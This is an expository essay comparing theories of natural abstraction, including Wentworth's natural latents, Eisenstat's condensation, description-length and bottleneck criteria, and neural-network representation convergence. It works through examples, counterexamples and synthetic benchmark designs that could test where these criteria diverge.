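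We can break the tie by choosing, from the shortest descriptions, the one that uses the fewest bits for the latent. Andrei Kolmogorov suggested a rule of this kind in the 1970s. Here it selects the setting, because every mediator contains the setting and so needs at least 3 bits.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation breaks the same tie by favoring descriptions that can answer questions about parts of the data using little text. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) compares it to an information desk where clerks keep material in binders, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk must fetch every binder with any of the relevant tags. The theory scores a description by the total amount of text fetched, and a lower score is better.

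In the formal version, a model can have one latent Y_A for each group A of observables, although most of these latents may be constants. The label A lists the observables to which the latent contributes. All the latents whose labels include a given observable must together determine it. A question is a group B of observables, and answering it requires every latent whose label overlaps B. Its conditioned score is

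score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every latent whose label contains A and more)

where the sum runs over every label A that overlaps B. Conditioning on the latents with larger labels is fair, because anyone who fetches Y_A has to fetch those latents too. The score can never be lower than H(X_B), the joint entropy of the observables in the question. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every possible question.

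Suppose students 1 and 2 share a pen, which is black or blue with equal probability each morning, while student 3 uses a pencil. The ink colour adds one bit that two of the three batches share. The table compares four ways of filing the same data.

| Where the shared information goes | Question about student 3 (bits) | Question about students 1 and 2 (bits) | Question about all three (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
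| Setting and colour repeated in each student's own binder | 540 | 1,082 | 1,622 |
| Setting and colour in a binder for all three | 541 | 1,078 | 1,615 |
| Setting in a binder for all three, colour repeated for students 1 and 2 | 540 | 1,079 | 1,616 |
| Setting in a binder for all three, colour in a binder for students 1 and 2 | 540 | 1,078 | 1,615 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Total length alone does not distinguish it from the arrangement that puts both facts in a binder for everyone.

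*A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C, 2026) shows the same effect with 36 points that form four clusters. A neural network that generates all the points from one long list of random numbers can describe the full set efficiently, but it scores badly on a question about a few points because answering requires the whole list. A model scores much better if it has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair of clusters and the shape all the clusters share.

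A perfect condensation must meet two conditions. The first is a form of redundancy restricted to a latent's label, where each observable in the label must determine the latent by itself. The second is an independence condition that plays the role of mediation. Given the latents whose labels strictly contain A, Y_A must be independent of every other latent except those whose labels lie inside A. Putting the ink colour in the binder for all three students breaks the redundancy condition, since student 3's batch does not reveal the colour. Repeating the colour in two separate binders breaks the independence condition.

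Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observables. A latent in either condensation, together with all the latents whose labels contain its own, determines the corresponding group in the other. Individual latents need not match. For example, a clerk could replace the ink colour with a note of whether the combination is one of blue with an even setting and black with an odd one, or one of the other two. The note alone doesn't reveal the colour, but the note and the setting together do.

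Demski points out that some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation. The random key, encrypted text and original message from the encryption example are a simple case. Any two of them are independent, so only a constant latent can be redundant across two of them. Each must go in its own binder, for a total of 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

### From a natural latent to a condensation and back

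Any natural latent gives a condensation directly. Gillen and Daniel C assign the natural latent to the label that contains every observable, put each observable in its own binder, and leave the rest empty. For a question B, the amount by which the score exceeds its minimum is then

H(L|X_B) + the dependence that remains among the observables in B once L is known

These terms are redundancy and mediation errors. If both are at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε. In the original water bath, where all the students use pencils, the setting is an exact mediator, so the excess is at most about two millionths of a bit.

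The reverse construction usually gives a weaker result. Gillen and Daniel C start with a condensation, choose a set of observables and combine all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The combined latent is a mediator, but it is redundant only in the weak sense. In the shared-pen example, the combined latent for all three students consists of the setting and the ink colour. Any two batches reveal both, but student 3's batch alone does not reveal the colour.

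A set of observables has a natural latent in the strong sense only if almost all the information shared within the set comes from latents that contribute to every member. The shared pen violates this condition for the three students together, so they have no near-exact natural latent. Students 1 and 3 share only the setting, which is a natural latent for that pair. For students 1 and 2, the setting and the colour together form a natural latent. A single condensation can therefore contain different natural latents for different groups of observables.

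Gillen and Daniel C also show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent for the same observables, the construction above turns both into perfect condensations. The label that contains every observable is the largest, so the condensation theorem implies that Alice's and Bob's latents determine each other. When both theories select temperature, they therefore don't provide two independent pieces of support.

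According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to describe the world. But the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this difference, since it too gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

Perfect condensation is almost as fragile as an exact natural latent. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore proposes a looser version that limits the number of latents and requires each one to be recoverable from any sufficiently large group of the observables in its label. In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. Recovering a die's bias takes a large collection of these sums.

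He outlines what agreement would mean in this version. If the labels in both condensations differ enough from one another, the latents match one to one. Without that assumption, a small set of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. This version would also handle a thousand students who take one reading each, since any hundred readings would determine the setting and nobody would have to sort them into batches beforehand.

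### What could explain the agreement?

The simplest explanation is that the theories are mathematically constrained to agree. Whenever a latent has tiny mediation and redundancy errors, every good mediator contains it, and rules that penalise unnecessary information remove almost everything else. This explanation predicts as much agreement in synthetic data as in natural data. We can test it by keeping the original pencils but reducing each student's batch to a single reading. One reading leaves 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the setting, so the near-exact constraint no longer applies.

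| Theory | 100 readings per student | One reading per student |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | The setting | The setting is a mediator but not a redund |
| Causal states | The setting, after merging nearly identical predictions | That student's own reading |
| Information bottleneck | The setting, for β above 1 | Different summaries for different values of β |
| Minimum description length | The setting, with the smallest latent breaking ties | The setting loses to one student's reading by about 0.9 bits |
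| Condensation | The setting, in a binder for all three | No perfect condensation |

The agreement disappears even though the technician still chooses one setting and all the readings still depend on it. So the theorem fully explains the batches, but it cannot establish how often real-world data resemble them.

The physical processes that make temperature and position near-exact natural latents are common. On this explanation, the theories should agree about most large systems near equilibrium and most solid objects in good light. They should agree less often when there are few signals or the signals' errors are strongly correlated. For example, three witnesses who each glimpsed a car for a second are more like the students with one reading than the students with a hundred.

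Another possibility is that theorists choose examples that fit. If only half of the latents people use satisfied every theory, five picked at random would all do so about 3% of the time, but a theorist who discarded the failures could always find five. If theorists are selecting examples this way, the agreement should weaken when somebody else chooses them, perhaps by drawing common nouns at random from a dictionary and estimating the errors for each.

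The published examples partly support this suspicion. Demski illustrates condensation with flips of a biased coin, and Eisenstat with rolls of biased dice. Both are repeated samples from a fixed source, as are the students' readings. Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and expects that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not fit even his looser definition.

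However, theorists also use examples that meet only some of the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell use a die of unknown bias to illustrate mediation alone, and the colour of the bicycle to illustrate redundancy alone. Only the gas is meant to show both properties. They also state that a natural latent does not always exist.

All three explanations are probably partly right. The theorem is certain where it applies, and it applies to some important physical systems whose data nobody selected. We need evidence beyond a few favourite examples to determine how far it extends to the rest of human vocabulary.

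### What similar networks have in common

Trained neural networks might seem to offer a better test, because theorists don't choose what the networks represent. The usual starting point is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

The main evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis is that vision and language networks represent matching data more similarly as the networks become more capable. Huh and colleagues measured this similarity with a score called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. They gave a vision network a set of pictures and a language network the matching captions. For each picture, they listed the k other pictures whose representations were closest in the vision network, then did the same for its caption in the language network. The score is the average fraction of matching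 items that the two lists share.

Three studies from 2026 drew different conclusions about what is shared:

- Gröger and colleagues concluded, after correcting for chance, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.
- Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapsed on larger sets of pictures unless k grew in proportion. They concluded that the shared structure is coarse.
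- You and colleagues, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. They concluded that networks also share global structure, but not exact distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the conflict arises because these studies measure different things. In the water bath, for example, suppose one network represents only the setting behind each batch, with negligible noise to break ties, while another represents the batch's exact average. Both networks receive the same 1,000 batches, about 125 for each setting. In both networks, a batch's ten nearest neighbours nearly always share its setting, but in the first they are a random ten of the roughly 124 other batches with that setting. The expected overlap between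 the two networks' sets of neighbours is therefore about 10/124, or 8%.

With a million batches, the same two networks have an overlap of only 0.008%. If k rises in proportion, from 10 to 10,000, the overlap returns to 8%. The networks share the setting perfectly in every case, and the score falls only because the ten nearest neighbours are so close together that irrelevant errors determine which inputs count as nearest. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. When they kept k in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly the same for k = 10 and k = 100. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is thus at least partly an effect of scale.

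The same pair of networks also shows that global similarity does not guarantee local similarity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common global score, compares all the distances in two representations, with 1 as a perfect match. It would be about 0.998 for these two networks, despite the 8% overlap. Global convergence guarantees local convergence only when the distances match exactly, although Gröger and colleagues argue that the first implies the second.

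Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. If someone pairs the inputs of two networks at random, their average CKA is

√(d1 × d2) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs and d1 and d2 are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 1,001 inputs, two representations with 100 effective dimensions would score 0.1 by chance, and two with 300 would score 0.3. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level, k/(m − 1), whatever the dimensions.

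Gröger and colleagues take the highest score over all pairs of layers and correct that maximum. The correction depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that gave the highest real score, so it can subtract too much, especially from larger networks. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the measured trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, a more cautious reading than either side's. The paper by You and colleagues also corrects a maximum over layers, so its distance-based scores could have the same problem.

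Their case for shared global structure is weaker than it looks for a different reason. Most of the apparently global score measures local similarity again. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the pairs of vision and language networks that Shi and colleagues examined, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the number of these shared links has not been shown to increase with network size.

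### Why convergence doesn't favour one theory

Even a perfect measurement of distances would miss part of what the theories predict, because the theories do not specify how a network encodes a latent. If one network represented temperature and another represented its cube, they would share a natural latent but place the same gases at different distances from one another.

Shi and colleagues prove that training objectives can create such differences. They consider two learners that each learn which inputs tend to occur together, using different versions of a method called contrastive learning. In a simplified model with enough data, one learner recovers the true squared distance D between two inputs. The other learns

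2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

where t is a fixed setting of the model. If t is one half, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so the two learners agree on every nearest neighbour and every spanning tree, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

Two training runs of a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input can produce different distances even with the same objective, because the distances depend on the network's random starting values. More data does not remove this difference, but a standard penalty on large weights does. Tests in these simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but some results from ordinary trained networks contradicted them. The theorems show only what is possible, so they don't establish what usually happens in large networks.

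A high similarity score does not show which property caused the agreement, as with the ten networks that all represented temperature. If the agreement has a probability of 95% under each theory, then by Bayes' rule observing it does not change the odds between them. A failure to converge would also count against all of them about equally.

Evidence from photographs and text is less clear, because nobody knows the mediation and redundancy errors of the latents behind them. But where those errors are small, larger networks and better similarity scores can't distinguish the theories, because their predicted latents differ by only a tiny fraction of a bit. The theories do make different predictions when there is one reading per student, so a researcher could learn something by checking which prediction the networks match.

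## Where do the criteria already disagree in natural data?

Some real-world latents, including climate trends, DNA sequences and the shapes of trees, fail at least one of the criteria, much as the water bath's setting does when each student takes one reading instead of a hundred. Some of these cases refute the idea that the criteria always coincide. Others show that it holds only approximately, or only in systems whose large and small features are clearly separate.

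### Weak signals

The world is warming by about 0.2 °C per decade, but a single weather station is a poor guide to this trend. Suppose a station's annual average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Even if the area warms at the global rate, the station's average for one decade has a 29% chance of being lower than its average for the decade before. For the combined average of 100 such stations whose variations are independent, the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

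The trend is therefore redundant across large groups of stations but not across individual ones. The same is true of averages over large samples of men and women, an example from Wentworth and Lorell. El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, also makes climate data less convenient than notebooks. It shifts temperatures in many parts of the world in the same year, so the stations' variations are correlated and adding stations helps less.

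*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how far the criteria must disagree when two observables are normally distributed. It starts from an identity that holds for any latent L and any two observables:

I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1) = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L)

The left side is the total redundancy error under the stochastic definition, and the last term is the mediation error. If the observables have a correlation of ρ, the largest of the three errors is always at least

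−½ log₂(1 − (ρ/(1 + ρ))²)

| Correlation | Shared information (bits) | Minimum for the largest error (bits) | Minimum as a share of the shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.21 | 7% |

The heights of two siblings have a correlation of about 0.5. No latent comes close to being natural for such a pair, even though people talk about tall families. As the correlation approaches 1, the smallest error any latent can achieve levels off at about 0.21 bits, while the shared information keeps growing. The criteria therefore approximately coincide for strongly related observables but not for weakly related ones.

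A related post, *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026), gives the example of two cameras, one showing the front of an elephant and the other showing the back. Neither picture determines the other, so almost nothing is exactly redundant. But a latent that explains all the agreement between the pictures may need to include the elephant's exact position, which is more than either picture reveals.

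### A walk with no natural dividing point

Sam Eisenstat has proposed several hard cases for his theory of condensation. The simplest is a random walk, in which a walker tosses a coin before each of 1,024 steps to decide whether to go left or right. The observables are the walker's positions after each step. A speck of dust drifting in water moves similarly.

Once you know the walker's position at any moment, the path before it doesn't help you predict the path after it. Alice can therefore use the position after step 512 as the latent that links the two halves of the walk. She then divides the halves at steps 256 and 768, and keeps dividing until she reaches individual steps. Bob does the same but makes his first division at step 341, a third of the way along. Both sets of latents explain all the dependence among the positions.

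Alice's first latent is close to natural for the two halves. It has about 5.5 bits of entropy, and the position one step earlier or later leaves only about 1 bit of uncertainty about it. But Bob's first latent leaves 4.8 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. This is consistent with the theorem about natural latents because Alice and Bob divide the data into different observables.

Their latents are still loosely related. Someone who knows only where the walk began can estimate Bob's first latent with a typical error of 18 steps. Knowing Alice's first latent reduces the error to 11 steps, and knowing her positions down to the sixth level of division reduces it to about 2. At each level, only the nearest known position on either side matters. Each of Bob's latents therefore corresponds to a few of Alice's, and Eisenstat expects his theorem to guarantee such a few-to-one match in general. The walk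 shows that learners who divide the data differently need not have matching latents, but it does not refute the claim that the criteria coincide for a given division.

### Structure at every scale

A magnet near its critical temperature has no preferred scale either. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. In a cold grid, nearly all the arrows point the same way. You can tell the majority direction from any large patch, and distant patches are almost independent given that direction. In a hot grid, distant patches share almost no information.

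At the critical temperature between these extremes, the grid has large regions of up arrows that contain islands of down arrows, which contain smaller islands of up arrows. On a large flat grid, the correlation between two arrows r spacings apart is about 0.7/r^(1/4), which gives 0.35 at 16 spacings and 0.18 at 256. The correlation falls so slowly that the smaller details don't stop mattering at any particular distance.

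Physicists summarise such a grid of arrows by replacing each block with one arrow that points the way most of the block's arrows do, then repeating the process. Three-by-three blocks give different summaries from five-by-five blocks. Eisenstat leaves open what his theorem implies about how two such schemes are related.

However, a magnet behaves like this over long distances only when it is extremely close to its critical temperature. In the flat model, at 1% above that temperature, correlations fade over about 57 spacings, so patches several hundred spacings apart are practically independent. The critical magnet shows that the coincidence is limited to systems with separate scales. This limit matters outside physics laboratories because clouds and coastlines also have similar shapes over a wide range of sizes.

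Eisenstat's other example is a picture of a tree. One latent describes the tree's position and rough shape, and others describe its branches. In his looser version of condensation, an observer must be able to recover a latent from any sufficiently large part of the data it affects. Recovering a large-scale latent also should not depend on the data about a small one.

Suppose the tree covers 10,000 pixels, a large branch covers 2,000 and a leaf covers 5. An observer can still see the tree's rough shape without the leaf's pixels, but may get it badly wrong without the branch's. So the leaf is clearly a separate latent from the tree, but the branch is not clearly separate.

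Counting pixels is also a crude test, because 100 pixels scattered over the tree reveal more about its shape than 100 in one corner. Eisenstat suggests requiring the visible pixels to come within a certain distance of every part of the tree, but this does not separate the tree from the branch. Yet people use both words without difficulty, so the example may show that the definition is too strict rather than that trees and branches are not natural abstractions.

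### Records that are costly to read

DNA is a clearer exception. Nearly every living cell in a spruce contains a copy of the tree's DNA, and other trees of the same species have mostly the same sequence. The shared sequence is highly redundant and accounts for much of what distant spruces have in common. But it is about 20 billion letters long, and biologists had no practical way to read DNA sequences until the 1970s. They had the concept of a species' sequence before then, so people can use a latent in their thinking before they can find its value.

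DNA sequences are a counterexample to the claim that real-world latents are always simple as well as redundant. Noise usually removes information this detailed, but cells correct most copying errors, leaving only about one mistake per billion letters. Such exceptions should be most common where evolution or engineering has produced machinery that preserves exact records.

Encrypted messages show how much computation reading can take. A few dozen characters of an encrypted English message are usually enough, in principle, to determine both the message and a 128-bit key, because nearly every wrong key produces gibberish. But a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try every key.

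Error-correcting codes can fail a different criterion, redundancy in the strong sense. A phone can read the web address in some QR codes even when nearly a third of the pattern is missing, so the address is redundant in the weak sense and takes little compute to decode. But it is not redundant in the strong sense, because one small corner of the pattern doesn't reveal it. Larger patches help with temperature but would not always help here, because even half of the pattern may be too little to decode.

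### Categories with fuzzy edges

Wentworth and Lorell treat the general properties of dogs as a latent. They divide dogs at random into sets of 1,000 or 10,000, each large enough to give a decent estimate of these properties. They accept that the estimates will be inexact and that the sets may be slightly dependent even when the properties are known.

For most animals, the muzzle, the paws or the bark alone would be enough to tell whether a particular animal is a dog. But if an animal is half wolf, more evidence only makes it clearer that the animal is a mixture. The more precise latent is the share of its ancestry that is dog, and the label "dog" rounds that share. If 1% of the animals were mixtures, and each body part of a mixture looked like a dog's or a wolf's at random, one body part would leave about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the label. In this case, the borderline animals show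 only that the criteria hold approximately.

Colour words divide a range in which intermediate shades are common. Any patch of a painted wall shows the wall's shade, but nothing about the wall determines where green ends and blue begins. Vietnamese uses a single basic word, *xanh*, for both colours. The shade meets the criteria much better than the colour category does, so a familiar word isn't always evidence of a natural boundary.

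### Slightly different beliefs

Alice and Bob have so far agreed on the probability of every observation, but real observers agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) showed that such small disagreements can make a large difference.

Suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits. X1 is the message that goes in, and X2 is what comes out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so that X2 = X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and produces random bits unrelated to the message. Each of them allows a chance of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15, that the other is right. If P0 is the distribution for a working cable and Q0 the distribution for a broken one, Alice's distribution P and Bob's distribution Q are

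P = (1 − 2^−50) P0 + 2^−50 Q0

Q = 2^−50 P0 + (1 − 2^−50) Q0

Under Alice's distribution, the message X1 is an exact mediator, and X2 leaves about a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about it. Under Bob's distribution, a constant is exactly redundant and leaves about a billionth of a bit of dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained. Both agents therefore have very good natural latents, although Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

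The KL divergence between the distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. More generally, if the message has N bits and each agent assigns the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−M, the divergence is about M bits and the latents differ by N bits. (*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives the divergence as 1/2^M in one line, but its calculation gives about M.) Since N can be much larger than M, a divergence that is small relative to the size of the system cannot guarantee similar latents.

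However, 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Alice expects the output to match the input, Bob expects it not to, and a single message would almost certainly show which of them is right. The example therefore doesn't show that agents who make nearly the same predictions can have completely different latents.

Readers of the post also questioned whether the result is a problem. One compared the result to a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. Such a paper may contain little information but could rightly change the concepts researchers use. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the working and broken cables, along with a probability for each hypothesis.

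This suggestion works with a small change to the latent. Let L be the message if the input and output match, and "broken" if they don't. Under both Alice's and Bob's distributions, L is a natural latent with errors of less than a trillionth of a bit. Alice and Bob can then use the same latent and disagree only about its likely value. Even if they thought the cable had a 50% chance of working, each redundancy error would be at most 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about whether it works.

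The same method applies to any mixture of hypotheses. If each hypothesis has its own natural latent, combining that latent with the identity of the correct hypothesis increases each redundancy error by at most the uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct. But Alice and Bob must both have considered the same hypotheses. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a related theorem that if a latent stays natural as the proportions of a mixture change, it is also natural for each component.

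Wentworth suggested a different repair, building the latent by resampling each observable given all the others. In the cable example, the two agents would then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data. A July 2024 addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* extends this to other distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

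Redundancy and sufficiency agree in the cable example, since both pick out the message under Alice's distribution and a constant under Bob's. The example does show that observers with roughly similar beliefs need not share their latents.

### How much depends on the observer?

In their 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, Erik and colleagues objected that its definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of a line or both to the right. The position of either particle reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them. If the arrangements on the two sides are mirror images, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

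Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. An observer's senses don't normally combine five distant patches of space into one signal. How someone describes the contents of each patch doesn't matter, because the description doesn't change the information in the patch. Erik and colleagues answered that physicists use the centre of mass, which combines information from every particle. They also pointed out that many local changes of description can add up to a global one.

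Wentworth's argument is convincing for eyes and cameras, whose signals come from particular places. It is weaker for scientific theories and for neural networks, which can mix their inputs. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems take the division as given, so they do not settle this dispute.

Goals can also influence which categories a learner uses. The critic who raised the example of creatures that cannot distinguish colours also imagined two systems playing a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim and a black four-by-four centre. If both must use short programs, the first should form the categories "top" and "bottom", and the second "rim" and "centre".

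The board starts in a random state, so its pixels share no information and only a constant is a natural latent. The categories come entirely from the scoring rules. This example refutes the claim that every useful abstraction is a natural latent, but it doesn't show that goals can change the natural latents in a given data set. A commenter added that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

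Another critic asked Wentworth whether an agent that cared only about the position of one gas molecule would still use pressure. He answered that it would, because chaos prevents any observer of limited precision from predicting the molecule's later position better than pressure, temperature and volume allow. But he agreed that observers with different senses could have different summaries. He expects agents with broad goals to pick up new abstractions when they need them, as people learned to see infrared light with thermal cameras.

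Other critics point out that the entropy of a gas depends on the choice of coarse-graining, which is how finely a physicist divides the atoms' possible positions and velocities into cells. But the size of the cells does not affect temperature. With a fixed number of atoms, making the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy.

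### What Wentworth conceded

Erik and colleagues also objected that the theorems available in 2023 dealt with information but not how a learner represents it. Two learners could have the same information in forms that neither could translate in practice, as with an encrypted message. Wentworth agreed completely and said representation had become his main focus. A theory that ignores representation cannot explain why natural latents are usually also easy to compute, which is part of the coincidence of the criteria.

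Wentworth also accepted the criticism that the theorems concentrated on infinite limits. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase any trace of it before it reached another galaxy. In a reply to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, he admitted underestimating how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. His later theorems with Lorell answer part of this criticism by including explicit error terms. They do not explain when a system has clearly separate scales, a question that the critical magnet and the tree leave open.

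Erik and colleagues were most concerned about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had announced a plan to test the hypothesis almost two years earlier, but there had been no major test. Wentworth replied that he had run fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Those checks tested for information that remains available at a distance, not specifically for redundant latents or minimal mediators, so they were not designed to show which criterion the networks followed.

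## How can a synthetic world separate the criteria and stay realistic?

Noisy notebooks, hidden parities and rotated points separate the criteria one at a time, which handwritten digits do not. But these three examples are so bare that a sceptic could dismiss any result from them as artificial.

### What makes a result artificial

Every synthetic data set lacks most of what nature contains, so a missing feature is not a fault in itself. A result is artificial if it holds only because the data lack something that learners encounter in nature. One can test for this by adding the missing feature and checking whether the result still holds.

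*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) does this with the Random Hierarchy Model, which is designed to imitate the way a picture contains a face, a face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. Each example starts as a random class label, which a rule rewrites as a short string of symbols. Further rules rewrite each symbol as a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m equally likely rewritings, which work like synonyms. A deep network's error stayed high until the network had about n_c × m^L training examples, where n_c is the number of classes, and then fell steeply.

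In this model every synonym is equally common, whereas a few words make up much of any real text. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made some rules at one level much more common than others. In classification, the error then declined gradually instead of falling steeply, so the steep fall was an artifact of equal frequencies. If a rule's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, for example, quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the error. But when a network had to predict the next symbol instead of the class, unequal frequencies changed only the details of the learning curve, and its overall slope still depended on the hierarchy.

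Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that experiments on people and animals have the same weakness. Mice typically need 10,000 trials to reach about 67% accuracy in a standard laboratory task with two choices, but mice exploring a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route after finding the reward about ten times. Simple settings can also make rival theories hard to tell apart. In a very small world, planning each route from scratch is about as fast as using routes worked out in advance, so researchers need a larger world to tell which method people use.

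Carvalho and Lampinen call an experiment more naturalistic if it covers more of the variation over which the theory should hold, for example by using stimuli that depend on many latents rather than only the interesting ones. This definition helps because it doesn't require an exact copy of nature, which would confound the four criteria again. They also want researchers to keep the simple experiments and extend them, since a complicated experiment is harder to interpret by itself.

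### How existing designs fare

Sam Eisenstat's dice construction separates redundancy from mediation. Suppose 50 dice have unknown biases, and someone rolls every pair 20 times and writes down only the totals. The 24,500 totals are independent given the biases, so the biases together are an exact mediator. A single total reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to 980 totals, enough to estimate its average roll to within about 0.08. The biases are therefore redundant across large groups of totals but not across individual totals.

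Eisenstat considers the construction artificial. It requires every die to contribute to many totals, and no two dice to contribute to nearly the same totals. In a photograph, some objects are rare, and a tree and its largest branch affect many of the same pixels. His one-to-one match between two observers' latents could therefore fail in natural data, leaving only his weaker few-to-one result.

The Random Hierarchy Model has the hierarchy that the dice lack, but its class label can be a poor example of a natural latent. If there are enough rules to produce every possible string of symbols, all strings are equally likely, so the left half of a string gives no information about the right half. Knowing the label makes the halves dependent, just as knowing a message makes its key and encrypted text dependent. The label is therefore neither redundant across the halves nor a mediator between them.

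Reducing the number of synonyms, m, can make part of a string enough to infer the label. But it also reduces the number of training examples a network needs, which is proportional to m^L, so one setting changes both redundancy and difficulty. A designer can avoid this by giving each observable its own complete string, with the same label but a fresh choice of synonyms. The label is then an exact natural latent between observables for any m.

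Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also made a version of the model that is much harder to learn. They arranged the rules so that no small group of neighbouring symbols gave any evidence about the label, which makes the task a generalisation of parity. Deep networks did little better than guessing on this version, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. If the rules can produce every string, the strings in the easy and hard versions have the same statistics, and only their labels differ. With eight classes, eight symbols and three levels of pairs, there are about 16.8 million strings. By the formula, a deep network needs only about 4,096 of them to learn the easy version.

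Those figures are for networks that receive the labels during training. A network that had to discover the label by comparing observables would probably need more examples.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removed another artificial feature, the fixed shape of the tree. Its rules can produce either two or three symbols, so a learner has to work out which symbols belong together. Some strings have more than one reading, just as "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or a subject followed by a verb. If the rules use a larger fraction of the possible pairs and triples, ambiguity increases until even the whole string doesn't determine the label. This fraction therefore controls redundancy, but it also changes how many examples a network needs. The designer can still measure the resulting redundancy,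 because a standard parsing algorithm gives the exact probability of each label.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has much more realistic features, although its purpose is to test sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's activity down into a few active features from a long list. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so *SynthSAEBench* generates artificial activity from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 are active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

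This data reproduced several patterns seen in real language models. The best autoencoder identified active features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the true answers, scored 0.974. As the designers made the features overlap more, one type of autoencoder reconstructed the activity better but identified the true features less well, so a researcher who could measure only reconstruction would have thought it was improving.

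These results give some reason to trust the benchmark's realism, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. The benchmark also doesn't separate the four criteria. Every feature is a direction that a simple linear calculation can detect, usually spread over all 768 numbers, so any large block of those numbers contains some trace of the feature. A designer could use the benchmark's features as a realistic background and add latents that are more carefully controlled.

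### Changing one setting at a time

It is safest to start with a process whose latent has all four properties. The designer then makes a second version without one of them and trains the same networks on both. Hermann and colleagues used this approach when they varied a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Reversibly re-encoding each observable on its own is especially useful because it leaves the shared information unchanged.

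The designer can add realistic features to both versions. Suppose the observables are weather stations, and neighbouring stations also record the same local showers. If each station has a separate rain gauge, the showers add local structure without changing the errors of the planted latents, but if the showers also disturb the other instruments, the designer has to recalculate those errors. The same applies to hierarchy, correlated features and unequal frequencies.

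The two versions should also match on anything easy to measure, such as the proportion of 1s and the correlations between readings at one station. Otherwise, a network could respond to one of these differences and the researcher would wrongly attribute the result to redundancy or simplicity. Training settings can cause a similar problem. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in a Tree?* that the best learning rate drifted steadily as the training data became more complex. A rate chosen for one version could therefore disadvantage the other, so it is better to tune the rate separately for each.

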